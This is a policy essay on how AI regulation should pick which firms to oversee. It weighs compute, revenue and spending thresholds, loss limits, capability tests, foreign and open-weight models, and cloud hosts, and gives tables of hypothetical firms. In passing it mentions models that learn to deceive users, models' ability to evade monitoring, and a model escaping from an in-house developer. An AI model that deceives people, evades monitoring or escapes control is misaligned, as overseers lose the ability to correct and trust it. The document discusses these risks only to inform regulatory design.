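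Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to screen staff who could sabotage its security, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures. Rules about the company could cover these failures, which fall outside rules about models.

A company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to do this would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for a dangerous model from a company well below that threshold. This gap is likely to grow as training methods improve, because a company may be able to match last year's best model for far less money.

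The same two writers are just as critical of rules based on use. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition was so broad that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules would also do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users could not see the problem. But some harms do depend on the setting. A model that misjudges loans is a problem for bank regulators, even if it writes excellent software.

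### A compute line that misses frontier models

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI released two models, o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, at about the time of the veto. Both models worked through a problem before answering, so more computing power at the time of use made them more capable. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

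It is also unclear what to count. A developer may use one model to write training material for another, restart a failed training run, or keep training a model while customers use it. A law has to specify whether each of these adds to the total, and two states could count the same model differently.

New evidence from Anthropic made the objection much stronger. Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

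Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may be exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This matters because lawmakers can apply the threshold in two ways. If the rules apply to each model separately, a Claude model below the threshold is exempt, however capable it is. If one model above the threshold subjects the whole company to the rules, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a possible intermediate step, Anthropic's smaller models may be covered too.

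Lowering the line would help for a while. Suppose a dangerous capability now takes *C* operations to train, the line is at *T*, and training becomes *e* times as efficient each year. Then

**years until the capability falls below the line = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(e)**

If *C* is 10²⁷ and efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for the capability falls below a threshold of 10²⁶ in about two years and below 10²⁵ in about four. Anthropic has proposed the 10²⁵ threshold since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

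David Sacks objects that a threshold this low would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. In October Sacks had said that some ideas in a bill he attributed to Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is weaker against the framework Anthropic published in June, which exempts small companies through revenue and spending thresholds. But successful start-ups could outgrow that exemption, and Sacks complained that the bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley.

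The figure of 10²⁷ operations is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure unless other companies use far more computing power than Anthropic, which they may. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he can't see their figures, which they keep secret. A regulator that sets a threshold in operations therefore needs the power to demand and check those figures so that it knows which companies exceed the threshold.

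### Measuring what models can do

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls with better algorithms as well as more computing power, but it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which may have its own dangers.

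Testing the finished model avoids this problem, but a company has a reason not to run the test if a dangerous result would bring it under strict rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also say that finding these abilities is one of the main purposes of regulation, so a law that applied only after somebody had found them would come too late.

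Anthropic proposes judging models on their final capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to developing new AI systems. It also proposes independent evaluators who can see a company's internal work, which would make it harder for the company to avoid examining its own models. A sensible law could use a spending threshold to decide which companies to examine and the test results to decide how strictly to regulate them. Smaller developers would be exempt unless a public test of a released model showed something alarming.

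### Firms that a regulator cannot reach

A foreign developer may exceed every threshold for oversight and still ignore the regulator. If it has no staff or property in the country, the worst penalty it faces is losing its business there, so the sanction *S* in the one-shot condition, G ≤ pS, can be no larger than the value of that business to the firm. A developer that earns $30 million a year from American customers may agree to a few tests to keep them, but one that gives its model away may lose almost nothing by refusing.

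Foreign models and open-weight models pose different problems for regulators. A foreign company's closed model runs on computers the company controls, so a government can order local businesses to stop using it and local networks to block it. A regulator can examine a domestic company's open-weight model before its release, but can't control it once people have downloaded it. If a model is both foreign and open-weight, a regulator can't examine it before release or cut off access afterward.

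A government can still regulate the companies that bring an open-weight model to users, including websites that distribute the weights, cloud companies that run the model for customers, and businesses that build it into their products. It could require cloud companies to test the model before offering it, add safeguards, and watch for customers who use it to attack others. It could also hold a bank or a hospital to the same standard whichever model it chose. Businesses could not then escape the rules by switching to a foreign model, which would reduce the shift to unregulated firms that makes partial regulation risky.

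Rules on the cloud companies that host AI models protect people less than their coverage suggests. Even if 80 percent of a model's use goes through these companies, a competent attacker will run the model on a private machine. The rules would mainly stop careless businesses and unskilled criminals.

An international agreement could instead try to prevent dangerous training by monitoring large clusters of chips. The LessWrong user backslashN argues that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for such plans, because smaller training runs are easier to hide. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require, and guesses that a model as capable as the first Fable would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods. Both are informal comments by people outside Anthropic, but they identify the computing power required for dangerous capabilities as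 the figure that designers of a monitoring agreement would most need to know.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that, if dangerous capabilities spread widely, restrictions on possessing models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry about the effect of such restrictions on personal liberty. They favour investing heavily in making essential services harder to attack, partly by using frontier models to defend them.

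### Five firms, four lines and three criteria

Five hypothetical firms show how much the choice of threshold affects which firms oversight reaches. The thresholds are 10²⁵ operations, 10²⁶ operations, $1 billion a year in AI research spending, and $500 million a year in revenue from models.

| Firm | Largest training run | AI research | Revenue from models | Lines it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
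| Leading developer, which sells access to closed models | 8 × 10²⁵ | $10 billion | $20 billion | 10²⁵, research, revenue |
| In-house developer, which uses its best model only for its own research | 2 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | $200 million | 10²⁵, 10²⁶, research |
| Cloud company, which trains no models | None | $300 million | None | None |
| Foreign open-weight developer | 5 × 10²⁵ | $400 million | $150 million | 10²⁵ |
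| Clinic that books appointments with a chatbot | None | None | None | None |

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations covers the in-house developer but misses the market leader, which trains its models more efficiently. A revenue threshold covers the market leader but misses the in-house developer. A research spending threshold covers both, as does Anthropic's combination of 10²⁵ operations with a revenue or spending test. The foreign developer crosses only the 10²⁵ threshold. None of the four thresholds covers the cloud company, so the law would need a separate test based on how many firms depend on it.

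The next table applies the three structural criteria to the same firms. Concentration describes a market as a whole, so the table gives each firm's market share instead.

| Firm | Market share | Network position | Observability | Suggested oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 40 percent | Central; 5,000 businesses need 20 days to switch | Outsiders can test released models but can't see into the laboratory | Enforced self-regulation, approval before release of the most dangerous models, and plans for customers to switch |
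| In-house developer | Under 1 percent | Marginal | Very poor | Enforced self-regulation, with a register of internal models and surprise inspections |
| Cloud company | 35 percent of cloud computing | Central; two large developers and thousands of businesses rely on it | Good for outages, poor for what customers train | Resilience rules, and identity checks on its largest customers |
| Foreign developer | Under 1 percent by revenue | Weak; users' copies would work without it | Anyone can test the model, but its training is hidden | Duties on hosts and deployers |
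| Clinic | Negligible | Marginal | Good; patients notice a missed booking | Existing health and privacy law |

The clinic needs no special AI regime under any of the criteria. That would change if its chatbot began to advise patients on medicines, because patients might not notice a wrong answer until it had harmed them.

They also agree that the leading developer needs close oversight. It is large, other businesses depend on it, and outsiders see only part of what it does. Whether its most dangerous models should also require approval depends on both the industry's structure and whether the available tests work. Tests for hacking are more likely to work than tests for loss of control.

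The cloud company's market share and network position both justify strict rules, but they do not determine what the rules should cover. The firm needs backup systems and spare capacity, but there is no reason to require a safety framework because it has no models of its own. The identity checks are included because of the models its customers might train.

The criteria conflict most sharply for the in-house developer. Its market share and network position are reasons to leave it alone, but its poor observability is a reason to send inspectors. Observability should take priority here, because the model's theft or escape would be dangerous even if the firm had no customers. This is a judgement about the size of those dangers, and someone who thinks them remote might ask only for regular reports.

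A company can be both an in-house developer and a market leader. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Anthropic would therefore need both the inspections suggested for the in-house developer and the release rules for the market leader.

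The three criteria don't account for how dangerous a model is. The foreign developer earns little, nobody would lose service if it closed, and anyone can examine its model, so a regulator who considered only industry structure would leave it alone. That would be a serious mistake if tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the test result should then outweigh all three criteria. The regulator could forbid cloud companies to offer the model, which would reduce casual misuse, but hospitals and power companies would still have to prepare for people who run their own copies.
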